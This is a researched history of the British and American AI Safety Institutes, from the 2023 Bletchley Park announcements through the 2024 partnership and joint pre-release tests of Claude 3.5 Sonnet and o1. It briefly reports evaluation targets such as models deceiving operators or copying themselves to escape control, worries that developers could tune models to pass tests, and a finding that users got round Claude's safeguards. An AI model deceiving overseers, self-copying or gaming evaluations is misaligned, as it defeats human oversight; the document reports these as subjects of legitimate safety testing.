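# The UK and US AI Safety Institutes: the rival announcements at Bletchley in 2023 and the partnership that followed

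## Britain's bid to lead on AI safety before the summit

On 26 October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised to establish "the world's first AI Safety Institute". Six days later, on the opening day of the international summit he was hosting at Bletchley Park, the United States announced its own institute. The following April, the two governments agreed to work together. By 2026 a dispute had arisen over which of them gets to test American models first.

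An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and studies how to make them safer. The tests, called model evaluations, are structured checks of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out what the British institute would test for first: abilities that help someone mount a cyberattack or obtain a biological or chemical weapon; harms to society such as manipulation and bias; ways to get round a model's safeguards; and signs that a model could escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself. The institute would not be a regulator. It would not certify models as safe or take responsibility for release decisions, so a company that disliked a result could still release its model.

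### Why a government wanted tests of its own

In 2023 the few companies that built the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, also tested them. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that later became the UK institute. He described the problem to the House of Lords that September, in evidence published as the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). He said leading researchers had left universities for start-ups such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which could raise the money for computing power, and frontier research had moved with them. When OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, it published a "system card" summarising its own safety tests and its reasons for thinking release appropriate. Hogarth called this an earnest effort, but he thought it untenable to keep letting companies assess their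 own models when the technology was this consequential.

Secrecy was a further reason for governments to test models themselves, since much of the knowledge needed to judge whether a model gives real help with a weapon is classified. The technology secretary, Donelan (2023), argued in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the same Lords committee, that only governments could run such tests and that private firms attempting them might run into legal trouble.

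The government had little in-house expertise to run the tests it wanted. According to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the technology department employed about 1,500 civil servants when Hogarth arrived in June. Only one was a frontier AI researcher, who had paused his PhD to take the job.

No British law required OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind to show officials a model before release, so the government needed the companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described British jurisdiction over the most powerful AI companies as minimal. In 2026, the journalist Paul Sandle reported that the British institute still received models under voluntary agreements.

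### Downing Street, Washington and London Tech Week

The taskforce originally had a rather different job. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for what it then called the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. The UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* is mostly about growth and public services. The money would build "sovereign" British capability, pay for infrastructure and procurement, and support the first public-service pilots within six months. Donelan described safety and reliability as the priority, but little in the announcement suggested that the team would later test whether American models could help people make bioweapons.

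On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. Altman and Amodei had already attended a meeting at the White House on 4 May with Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo (White House, 2023). Harris and Raimondo announced the American institute in November.

Accounts differ on what the three men agreed to in London. In the joint statement, published as the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they agreed to "work closely" with the taskforce, and there is no mention of access to unreleased models. TIME, drawing on two people with knowledge of the meeting, reported that Sunak surprised his guests by turning the conversation to risk, and that he got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test new models before release. In TIME's account, Sunak supposedly also asked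 why the three had signed a declaration ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, yet that declaration came out only the following week. Either they had already signed and he knew it, or someone misremembered two conversations as one. The access deal is better supported, because Sunak announced it publicly within three weeks.

Before that, Sunak went to Washington. On 7 June his office announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* promoted Britain as able to act faster on a rapidly changing technology because it was outside the European Union. Sceptics saw Brexit as a disadvantage. Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* (2023) reported that Sunak hoped to establish a global AI watchdog in London, but that critics pointed out that American and EU officials had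 met in Sweden the month before to discuss AI rules without inviting Britain. Sunak responded by citing his meeting with the three chief executives.

He got his endorsement the next day. "We're looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall," said Biden (2023), in *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*. The effort was to bring together a group of nations and work out a proposal for handling AI. Biden was giving Britain a convening role. He did not offer to let it test American models on anyone else's behalf, and he did not mention a watchdog in London.

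Sunak raised the bid on 12 June at London Tech Week, an industry conference. Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, said he wanted to make Britain "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". He did not mention research or testing in that sentence, and he did not explain who would write the rules or whom they would bind. In the same speech he announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes.

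### The request for the weights

TIME reported that officials had negotiated that phrase with the companies but not the technical terms, and a small team in Downing Street then had to work out what it meant. Testers might send questions through an API, a connection to a model running on the company's own computers, and read the answers. Alternatively, the company might hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A government could then run the model on its own secure machines, ask it classified questions and study its internal workings, but it would also hold a complete copy of the company's most valuable product.

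The companies said little about this in public at first. Tech Monitor asked all three in June how access would work, and only Anthropic answered, with a general statement of support. In July, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark imagined a government telling a company that it could release a model only if official experts had checked it for misuse (Clark, 2023, *What should the UK’s £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*). The experts would then sample from the model "via an API or other such scheme". The taskforce would load a model onto its own machines only if the developer had already made it widely available, as Meta had with LLaMA.

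According to TIME, the British government requested full access to the weights of the companies' AI models, which the companies considered a non-starter. They had spent millions of dollars on security to stop hostile actors from stealing the weights, and if they gave them to one government, others would ask too, including undemocratic ones. Officials then realised they could run the tests they had in mind through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

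TIME does not date the retreat, but the talks were still under way on 29 September, when Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies' Technology* (2023) relayed a Financial Times report that officials were negotiating to examine the internal workings of the companies' models. Neowin's *UK government wants firms to explain the inner workings of their AIs*, summarising the same story, said the officials wanted to inspect the models' weights, among other things. These reports are hard to reconcile with the taskforce's progress report of 7 September, in which Hogarth wrote that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access". The June promise was of early or priority access, and the government was still trying to get deep access.

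Company staff who could watch tests run on their own computers might adjust a model to pass them. Under a compromise described by TIME, the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers would keep classified material out of their questions and use stand-ins. For example, Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, said that a model able to give detailed experimental advice about a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. This seems a sound way to measure general skill, though it cannot show whether a model has learned a particular secret. Irving told TIME that the institute would ask for the models' weights again, "more intensely", if it came to need them.

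Officials concluded from the affair that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than winning any single argument with them, because only the companies could give officials access to the models.

### From taskforce to institute

The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, issued on 18 June, made safety research a key focus of the taskforce's work in the months before the summit. On 7 September the government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce, explaining in a statement to Parliament that the change acknowledged the team's role in evaluating risk at the frontier. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Its outside partners included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

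The taskforce was still small when Hogarth appeared before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September. He had ten researchers with expertise in frontier AI, and he said private employers were offering such people ten times the pay. Baroness Harding remarked that £100 million ought to buy quite a lot of them. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who gave evidence beside him, supported the effort but thought Britain should be pursuing the security work with Canada. He told the committee that the United States "can ignore one of us on our own ...". In a second progress report on 30 October, Hogarth (2023) said the research team's capacity had tripled.

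This team was in place when Sunak spoke at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it, and that they had an incentive to build the best models quickest. He proposed building the expertise inside government. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, because his government favoured innovation on principle and because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The new institute would examine each new type of model for risks ranging from bias to the most extreme, and he would "make the work of our Safety Institute available to the world".

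Britain's offer had changed considerably since June, from a home for global regulation to test results for the world. Critics thought the position incoherent. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) quoted Dragos Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, as saying it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then do nothing about it. Sunak's point about ignorance is a reasonable argument against detailed rules on how to build a model, but a much weaker one against a simple duty to submit models for testing, because testing is how a government would come to understand them. He left open whether companies would have to submit their models.

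Most of what he described that day already existed. The £100 million, which he presented as more than any other country had put into AI safety, was the taskforce's money from April. (The speech also mentions a separate £100 million for using AI to find treatments for diseases.) The taskforce also already had the researchers and the companies' promise of access. The new elements were the decision to create an institute, its name, and the offer to share its work abroad. The UK Government's press release that day, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, concentrated on three papers about AI risk and did not mention an institute.

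A week later, in the policy paper that accompanied the formal launch on 2 November, the UK Government explained that the taskforce would become the institute, a permanent body still chaired by Hogarth and with the existing research team at its core. The work on using AI in public services and building up British capability, which had been the main aim in April, would stay in the technology department. Ministers promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. The companies had promised the taskforce access, so the government said it would "seek" the same for the institute.

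When Sunak announced "the world's first" AI safety institute on 26 October, no other government had announced one, and Britain already had a working team in its taskforce, which was several months old. But he launched the institute itself a week later, and the American announcements came in between.

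## The American announcements of 1 November 2023 and the friction they caused

On Monday 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Developers of models that posed risks to national security, the economy, public health or safety would have to give the US government the results of their safety tests before releasing those models, as Sandle and Shepardson reported in *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (2023). Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct private industry for the sake of national defence. Many top companies had already agreed to such disclosures that summer, so this part of the order mostly turned a promise into a duty, according to Nover, in *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*

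Britain had nothing comparable. Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt wrote in a POLITICO article, later reprinted by the Tech Oversight Project, an American advocacy group, as *FLASHBACK* (2024), that the leading companies were working with Britain voluntarily, while the American order required them to hand over information. The difference was slightly smaller than it sounds, because the order covered the results of tests that the companies ran themselves, whereas the British taskforce wanted to run its own tests.

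### Raimondo at Bletchley Park

The summit opened on the morning of Wednesday 1 November. The UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), listed Donelan first, followed by comments from "nations at the frontier of AI development". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo used her opening remarks to announce an American institute, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*.

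The institute would sit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) said it would help develop standards for safety, security and testing, and provide "testing environments" for evaluating known and emerging risks. It would also launch a consortium with universities, companies and non-profits. Raimondo welcomed the British institute and committed the United States to a formal partnership between the two institutes.

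The British institute was a research team that would test models itself, while the American one belonged to an agency that writes standards, and much of what Raimondo described would help other people do the testing. In a press release, *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), the US Department of Commerce gave the American institute the lead in the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", and added standards for authenticating AI-generated content to its work. The White House went further in its *FACT SHEET* (2023), saying that the institute would carry out its own evaluations, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on matters such as watermarking and discrimination by algorithms.

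Congress had appropriated no money for the US institute, and NIST had only about 20 employees working on emerging technologies and responsible AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Britain had already put £100 million into its taskforce.

Accounts of the rivalry have long repeated a remark of Raimondo's about competition between nations. Her prepared text said that "even as nations compete vigorously", they had to look for global solutions to global problems. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) quoted her as telling the summit that "we will compete as nations". She probably did use Bloomberg's wording, because she plainly departed from her script elsewhere. Sandle and Shepardson quoted her telling the audience that she would "almost certainly be calling on many of you" to join the consortium and that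 the private sector "must step up", and neither phrase is in the published text.

The spoken version is blunter, since "we" includes her own country among the competitors, but it is still weak evidence of a quarrel with Britain. In both versions she attached the remark to a call for cooperation. In the prepared text she then immediately cited the superpowers of the nuclear age, which had agreed on "global mechanisms of assurance" despite their rivalry. China, which had a vice-minister at the summit, fits that comparison much better than Britain does.

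### Harris at the US Embassy

Vice President Kamala Harris spoke some hours later at the US Embassy in London, about 50 miles away. She walked to the podium at 1:44 pm and finished at 1:59 pm (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*). By then, Raimondo had already announced the American institute. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired one of the summit's roundtables, said in his closing remarks that delegates had heard "this morning" about both a British and an American institute. A copy of the Reuters story on Raimondo's speech lists a first publication time of 7:20 am, without a time zone. If that is New York time, it was 11:20 am in London, more than two hours before Harris began.

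Many accounts blur the two speeches. *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*, in the trade publication MeriTalk, placed Harris and Raimondo together at an "AI Summit in London", although the summit was at Bletchley Park and Harris did not attend until the next day. The Commerce Department's release may have encouraged the mistake by mentioning Raimondo's participation in the summit "with Vice President Kamala Harris". Other reports, including Perrigo's (2023) *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* for TIME, credited Harris alone with the announcement. Adding to the confusion, Harris was due to promote the institute again at Bletchley Park on 2 November, in sessions closed to most of the press, according to a White House official quoted in Green's (2023) *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*.

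The speeches differed in tone and in what they said about Britain. Raimondo thanked her hosts and talked about "the unique dangers of the most advanced AI", which was the summit's subject. Harris mentioned the summit once, to say she would attend it the next day, and did not mention the British institute. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said briefly that she and Biden "have established" the American institute, and that it would create rigorous standards for testing whether models were safe for public use.

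Most of Harris's speech was an argument about what AI safety means. The British government had invited its guests to consider the risks of AI "especially at the frontier of development" (*About the AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023). Harris accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity and demanded global action, but she also described harms that were already occurring. Her examples were an elderly man thrown off his healthcare plan by a faulty algorithm, a woman threatened by an abusive partner with faked explicit photographs, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were not existential for the people who suffered them. She concluded that a definition of AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals, communities and institutions.

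This widened the agenda to include civil rights and consumer protection, which regulators and courts would have to enforce. A government can test a model for bioweapon skills in a laboratory, but whether an insurer's algorithm wrongly cuts off a pensioner depends on how the insurer uses it. Harris said that without regulation and strong oversight some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing, and she called for legislation. Six days earlier Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

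The British side did not accept that it had ignored present harms. Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official on the summit, told reporters that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown", because companies were already training much more powerful models. He had a point about the institute, whose early tests were to cover bias and other effects on society. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo that the summit had at first looked likely to be almost entirely about distant harms, but that its scope seemed to have shifted late in the process. If so, the summit had already begun to change in the direction Harris wanted.

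White House staff told reporters in background notes for the speech that Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and present American domestic policy as a model for the world. Her aides told POLITICO that one goal was to show every country, including Britain, that the American approach should be the blueprint. Officials also said she had pressed colleagues since June to finish the executive order so that she would have something to announce.

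### The launch on 2 November

Sunak launched the British institute on the summit's second day. In a supportive statement for the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Raimondo said that the British and American institutes would "work together in lockstep". She had used the phrase more broadly the day before, when she promised in her own department's release to work "in lockstep with our international partners and allies".

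The British government announced in the same release that it had "agreed" a partnership with the US institute, and another with Singapore. This overstated the agreement with the US, since the US institute barely existed and Raimondo had only committed to setting up a partnership. The two governments did not sign one until the following April.

The summit also produced the Bletchley Declaration, issued on the first day by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. It recognised both short-term and longer-term risks from AI and committed the signatories to cooperate in identifying and reducing them. On the second day, Sunak announced that AI companies had agreed to give governments early access to their models for safety testing. Perrigo found the deal short on detail, since Sunak did not explain how it differed from the companies' promise to Britain in June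 or whether it included the models' weights. Sunak's wording had changed, however, from access for Britain in June to access for "governments" in November.

Sunak's phrase "the world's first AI Safety Institute" was open to challenge by the time of the launch. Harris had said the day before that the United States had already established its institute, which would make the American body a day older than the British one. But Raimondo said that morning that the United States "will create" an institute, and her department also used the future tense. Britain's institute opened with the taskforce's staff and money, so it was the first to operate as well as the first to be announced. The UK Government's policy paper for the launch made the broader claim that it was the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest. That is also reasonable if the taskforce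 is counted as part of the institute. By 2 November, however, Britain could no longer claim to be the only country with such plans.

### What reporters heard

Reuters reported the most concrete complaints. According to *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum' of AI* (MacAskill and Coulter, 2023), some British executives and lawmakers questioned the timing of Harris's speech and suggested that Washington was trying to overshadow Sunak. Two sources told Reuters that Harris had invited several research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy on the Wednesday, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley Park early. Sachin Dev Duggal, founder of the London company Builder.ai, called this "a huge issue" that undermined the summit's focus. The article named no other critics and did not report how many people left early.

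Officials in London denied any concern and told Reuters that they wanted more voices in the debate. A source in the technology department was slightly less diplomatic, saying it was "not necessarily a bad thing" that the Americans had timed a "policy blitz" to coincide with the summit, but "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early". This was about as close as any British official came to complaining, and the source did not object to the new institute.

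Bloomberg quoted Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, as saying that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit". He called the timing "insensitive" because Sunak was trying to show the world that Britain was in the lead. Bloomberg also reported that Harris spoke away from the conference to allow for more press attention, and that her team was pleased with the attention she got.

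The Guardian reported that British officials were disappointed because they had wanted other countries to accept Britain's taskforce as the international hub for testing. An American institute with its own testing role did not fit that plan.

Both governments responded quickly. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had informed London months earlier of its plan to open an institute, and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and the policy announcements. Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development" and said he had wanted the summit to lead to close work with countries like the United States. When POLITICO asked whether Washington had upstaged him with the executive order, he replied, "I think actually the opposite." James Cleverly, the foreign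 secretary, told TIME, "This isn't about hoarding, this is about sharing."

Sunak had been just as warm in person when he received Harris at Downing Street on the Wednesday evening. He told her that her speech was "incredibly significant", and his office recorded that he welcomed the new institute (UK government, 2023, *PM meeting with US Vice President Kamala Harris*). A prime minister in his position could hardly have said anything else, so his praise is poor evidence of how his staff felt.

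### Surprise, upstaging and a lost role

These reports conflate the claims that the Americans surprised Britain, upstaged it, and deprived it of a role it wanted. Each claim needs its own evidence.

There is little evidence that the American announcements surprised the British government. The White House had announced on 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech, that Harris would give "a major policy speech" on AI in London on 1 November and attend the summit on 2 November (Allen, 2023, *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen*). That notice does not mention an institute. The main evidence that London also knew about the institute comes from a single unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg and had an obvious interest in making the two governments look coordinated. But no reporter found anyone in government who said the opposite, and Raimondo's prepared text welcomed the British institute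 and promised a partnership. Some advance contact seems very likely, though the claim of "months" is harder to confirm.

If the official was right, Sunak already knew that an American institute was coming when he promised "the world's first" on 26 October. His claim would still have been accurate, but it would look more like an attempt to get ahead of an ally. No source reports that this was his motive.

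Upstaging is easier to show, at least for the first day, because it does not require guessing at private feelings. The White House wanted Harris to reassert American leadership and scheduled her speech for the summit's opening afternoon. POLITICO's story began with the line "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss". This does not prove that she meant to damage the summit, and the unnamed executives and lawmakers who suspected she did gave Reuters no evidence of her intentions.

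The American institute probably caused less friction than Biden's executive order, which Nover thought had drawn some attention away from Sunak because it gave people more to study than the declaration did. Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes* (2023), by contrast, treated the two institutes as the summit's most concrete result and as a sign of close cooperation. Sunak still got China's signature on his declaration, and he came out of the two days rather well. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged that the results would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes" two weeks earlier (Gill, 2023, *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*). He also thought that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of global leadership.

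The claim about a lost role has the most substance and relies least on unnamed officials. The wish to make the taskforce an international testing hub comes from the Guardian's report, but the broader ambition was public. In June, Sunak had offered Britain as the home of global AI safety regulation, and on 2 November his government was still calling the institute a "global hub" that put Britain in "prime position to become the home of AI safety". A single hub would have required the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, to rely on British tests. Raimondo instead proposed a partnership between two national institutes.

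Britain had never been the one place where governments sent models for testing, and on 1 November it lost the prospect of becoming so. Biden had backed Britain in June as a convener, and nobody in his administration is on record as offering more. Some companies may also have regretted the change, since POLITICO's reporters heard that AI companies were privately worried about a proliferation of institutes that all wanted to look inside their models. The reporters also saw "question marks" over how the two institutes would collaborate, given Washington's nervousness about national security. For the moment Britain was relying on its head start, since the American institute had yet to be built.

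## The April 2024 memorandum and the first joint tests

On 1 April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo met in Washington and signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. Such memoranda set out what two governments intend to do together and normally have no legal force. Raimondo had promised a formal partnership at Bletchley Park, and in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo* she called the signing "the culmination of that commitment". The partnership took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. GZERO Media's *The US, UK forge truce on AI* described it as the world's first bilateral agreement on AI safety. The title called it a truce, although neither government had ever admitted to a dispute.

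### What the two governments promised

The publicly known terms come from *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a short summary the UK government issued the next day. The general aim was an "interoperable" programme of work, so that each institute could use the other's methods and findings.

The institutes would develop a shared approach to model evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes. They would also carry out at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model". This was the only commitment with a number, and it was modest, because a government can test a model already on the market without asking its developer for early access.

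Under the memorandum, the two institutes would work together on technical research, partly to bring British and American policies on AI safety and security closer together. They would also "explore" staff exchanges, but did not commit to making any.

The two institutes would share information across all their activities, as far as national laws, regulations and contracts allowed. The exception for contracts matters because both institutes depended on companies for access to unreleased models. If a company let one institute test a model on condition that it not share the results, the memorandum would not override that condition.

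Finally, both governments would seek similar partnerships with other countries and work with them on international standards for safety testing.

Most of these commitments are worded with "intend to", a phrase governments use to avoid a legal obligation. In British practice, a memorandum of understanding makes political commitments, not legal ones, according to the UK Parliament's guide to procedure. A Council of Europe table of wording for non-binding documents advises against "agreement" as a title and "undertake" as a verb, but notes that some states use "memorandum of understanding" for binding documents. The United States is one of them, so the verbs are better evidence than the title of whether this memorandum is binding. Because its operative lines use "intend to", either government could presumably stop cooperating without breaking international law.

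The two governments do not appear to have published the full text. The British web page for the memorandum has only the summary of its "key elements" and lists no changes since 2 April 2024. Donelan's written statement two weeks later, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024), repeats the commitments almost word for word and adds that the institutes were already working together.

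It is unclear whether the agreement covers access to models. UK AISI said in a one-line notice, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, that the agreement would let the two institutes "share model access". The government's summary mentions sharing only information. Sharing access would be a much bigger step, since it would mean passing on something that a company had granted to one government. Either the full memorandum goes further than the summary, or the notice paraphrased it loosely.

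### More money in London, more leverage in Washington

The UK institute was well ahead of its US partner in the spring of 2024. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal directed its research, and Jade Leung had become chief technology officer. It had already tested a frontier model before release. Three people later told TIME that Google's Gemini Ultra was among the models the institute had tested before release.

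The US institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, attended the Seoul AI summit that May. Her institute had far less money than its UK counterpart. It received $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, while the overall budget of its parent agency, NIST, fell by more than 10%, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation. That advocacy group was arguing for more funding, but TIME also reported that the institute was housed in "moldy offices in Maryland and Colorado".

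TIME estimated that the UK institute, with £100 million ($127 million), had around ten times the American budget. Ministers had announced the £100 million for the taskforce in April 2023, and TIME did not say how many years it covered. The American figure was for a single year, so the ratio is rough. In *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, ranked the United States behind Britain, the EU, Canada and Singapore in total funding announced, but called it "middling at best" after converting the sums to annual amounts. The UK institute was clearly better funded, though probably not by a factor of ten in yearly spending.

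Britain's advantage in access to AI models was less secure. By June 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all promised Britain early access. A year later, the UK institute was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (Hersey, 2024).

On 29 August 2024 the US institute signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These set out how it would receive major new models from each company before and after release, and how it would work with them on research into measuring and reducing risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute also planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements "in close collaboration" with its British partner. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and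 Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

On paper, the US institute had obtained much the same voluntary access as the UK institute. But both companies are American, and the US government can put pressure on them in ways that Britain cannot. Biden's executive order had already required developers to hand over the results of their own safety tests. In October 2024 he issued a national-security memorandum that told the US institute to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) on classified evaluations. TIME concluded that the US institute might be better placed to lead, by securing access for itself alone "should it come to that". The UK institute could offer companies experienced testers and a record of discretion, but it had little leverage over a company that stopped cooperating.

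### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In the autumn of 2024 the institutes tested two models before release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. They gave each developer their initial findings before the launch and published their reports in the weeks afterwards.

In the first joint tests, the two AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) ran separate tests but worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings, as they explained in their technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The news service MLex put "joint" in quotation marks in *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) and called the testing "parallel", which seems about right.

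Staff at both institutes first ran a practice set of tasks to find faults in their own set-up that might hold the model back. They corrected those and then ran the full tests. In many of the tasks the model worked as an agent. It received a goal and some software tools, proposed an action, received the result and tried again until it succeeded or ran out of steps. In the hacking challenges, the model had to find a hidden string of text in a target computer system. The institutes counted a challenge as solved if any of the model's ten attempts succeeded.

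The US institute relied mainly on public benchmarks, while the UK institute used many tasks it had developed privately. Private tasks are less likely to appear in a model's training data, but outsiders cannot easily check the results. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the US institute also had help on o1 from experts at the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. Their help partly made up for the institute's lack of staff.

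The table gives the main scores, with the best score among the older models tested for comparison in brackets.

| Test | Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level | UK | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking, "apprentice" level | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
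| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

An "apprentice" here is someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. The machine-learning score runs from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the most improvement humans had achieved).

Many of the differences are too small to mean much. The upgraded Claude model scored 36% on the apprentice-level challenges in the November report and 46% in the December report on o1, where it served as a comparison model. The UK institute had only 14 challenges at that level in the first report and 13 in the second, so solving one more or fewer moves the score by at least seven points. In the overview of the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also mistakenly gave o1 a score of 46% on these challenges, but their detailed results and NIST's summary both have 36%.

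o1 showed its clearest new ability on the American hacking challenges, where it solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved and three more, all in cryptography. The early version that OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, which may partly explain its weak software-engineering score. The institutes adapted their set-up to help it recover from errors, but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher.

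Only the US institute published results on biology. It used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research and compared the models with human experts. Claude did worse than the experts on laboratory protocols, cloning experiments and scientific figures, and about as well on tables. When the US institute gave Claude software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about those sequences. The o1 model was broadly comparable to the best of the older models. The UK institute withheld its biology findings both times. Its leaders had explained that results often contain sensitive material (Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*).

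Both institutes also tested the safeguards on Claude, though not those on o1, and found that users could get round them. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* described this as consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

The institutes wrote that their findings were preliminary, covered a narrow set of risks, and should not be read as an indication that a model was safe. Neither report gave a judgment on whether to release the model. The scores are now out of date. The *o1* page from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one ranking, places the model first of 86 at its release and 124th of 248 by 2026.

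### How far the institutes kept their promises

The institutes made progress toward a shared approach to evaluation. In May 2024 the UK institute publicly released Inspect, its software for running evaluations. By the time of the o1 test, the US institute had modified its hacking benchmark to run agents based on Inspect. The institutes also described their agents and scoring in common terms. But they did not give the models the same tests, so neither institute's results can directly confirm the other's.

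The tests of Claude and o1 do not appear to have met the pledge to test a publicly accessible model, because neither model was public yet. They were harder to arrange than the test the governments had promised, because they required the developers' cooperation. The institutes arguably met the pledge incidentally, by running the same tests on older models that were already on sale.

A better candidate is an exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had made freely available. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led it in the autumn of 2024. It fits the wording of the pledge, but it was for a wider group of countries and covered general academic knowledge, false statements and performance in different languages, not hacking or biological weapons. Ilott and Leung wrote that November that the UK institute had conducted "several joint testing exercises with the US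 government". They did not name the models, so the two institutes may also have run a test together without other countries.

The institutes were sharing test results within three months of the signing. When Anthropic launched the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, it said that the UK institute had tested the model beforehand and shared the results with the US institute. Through the partnership, the US institute received findings about an American model two months before it had an access agreement with Anthropic.

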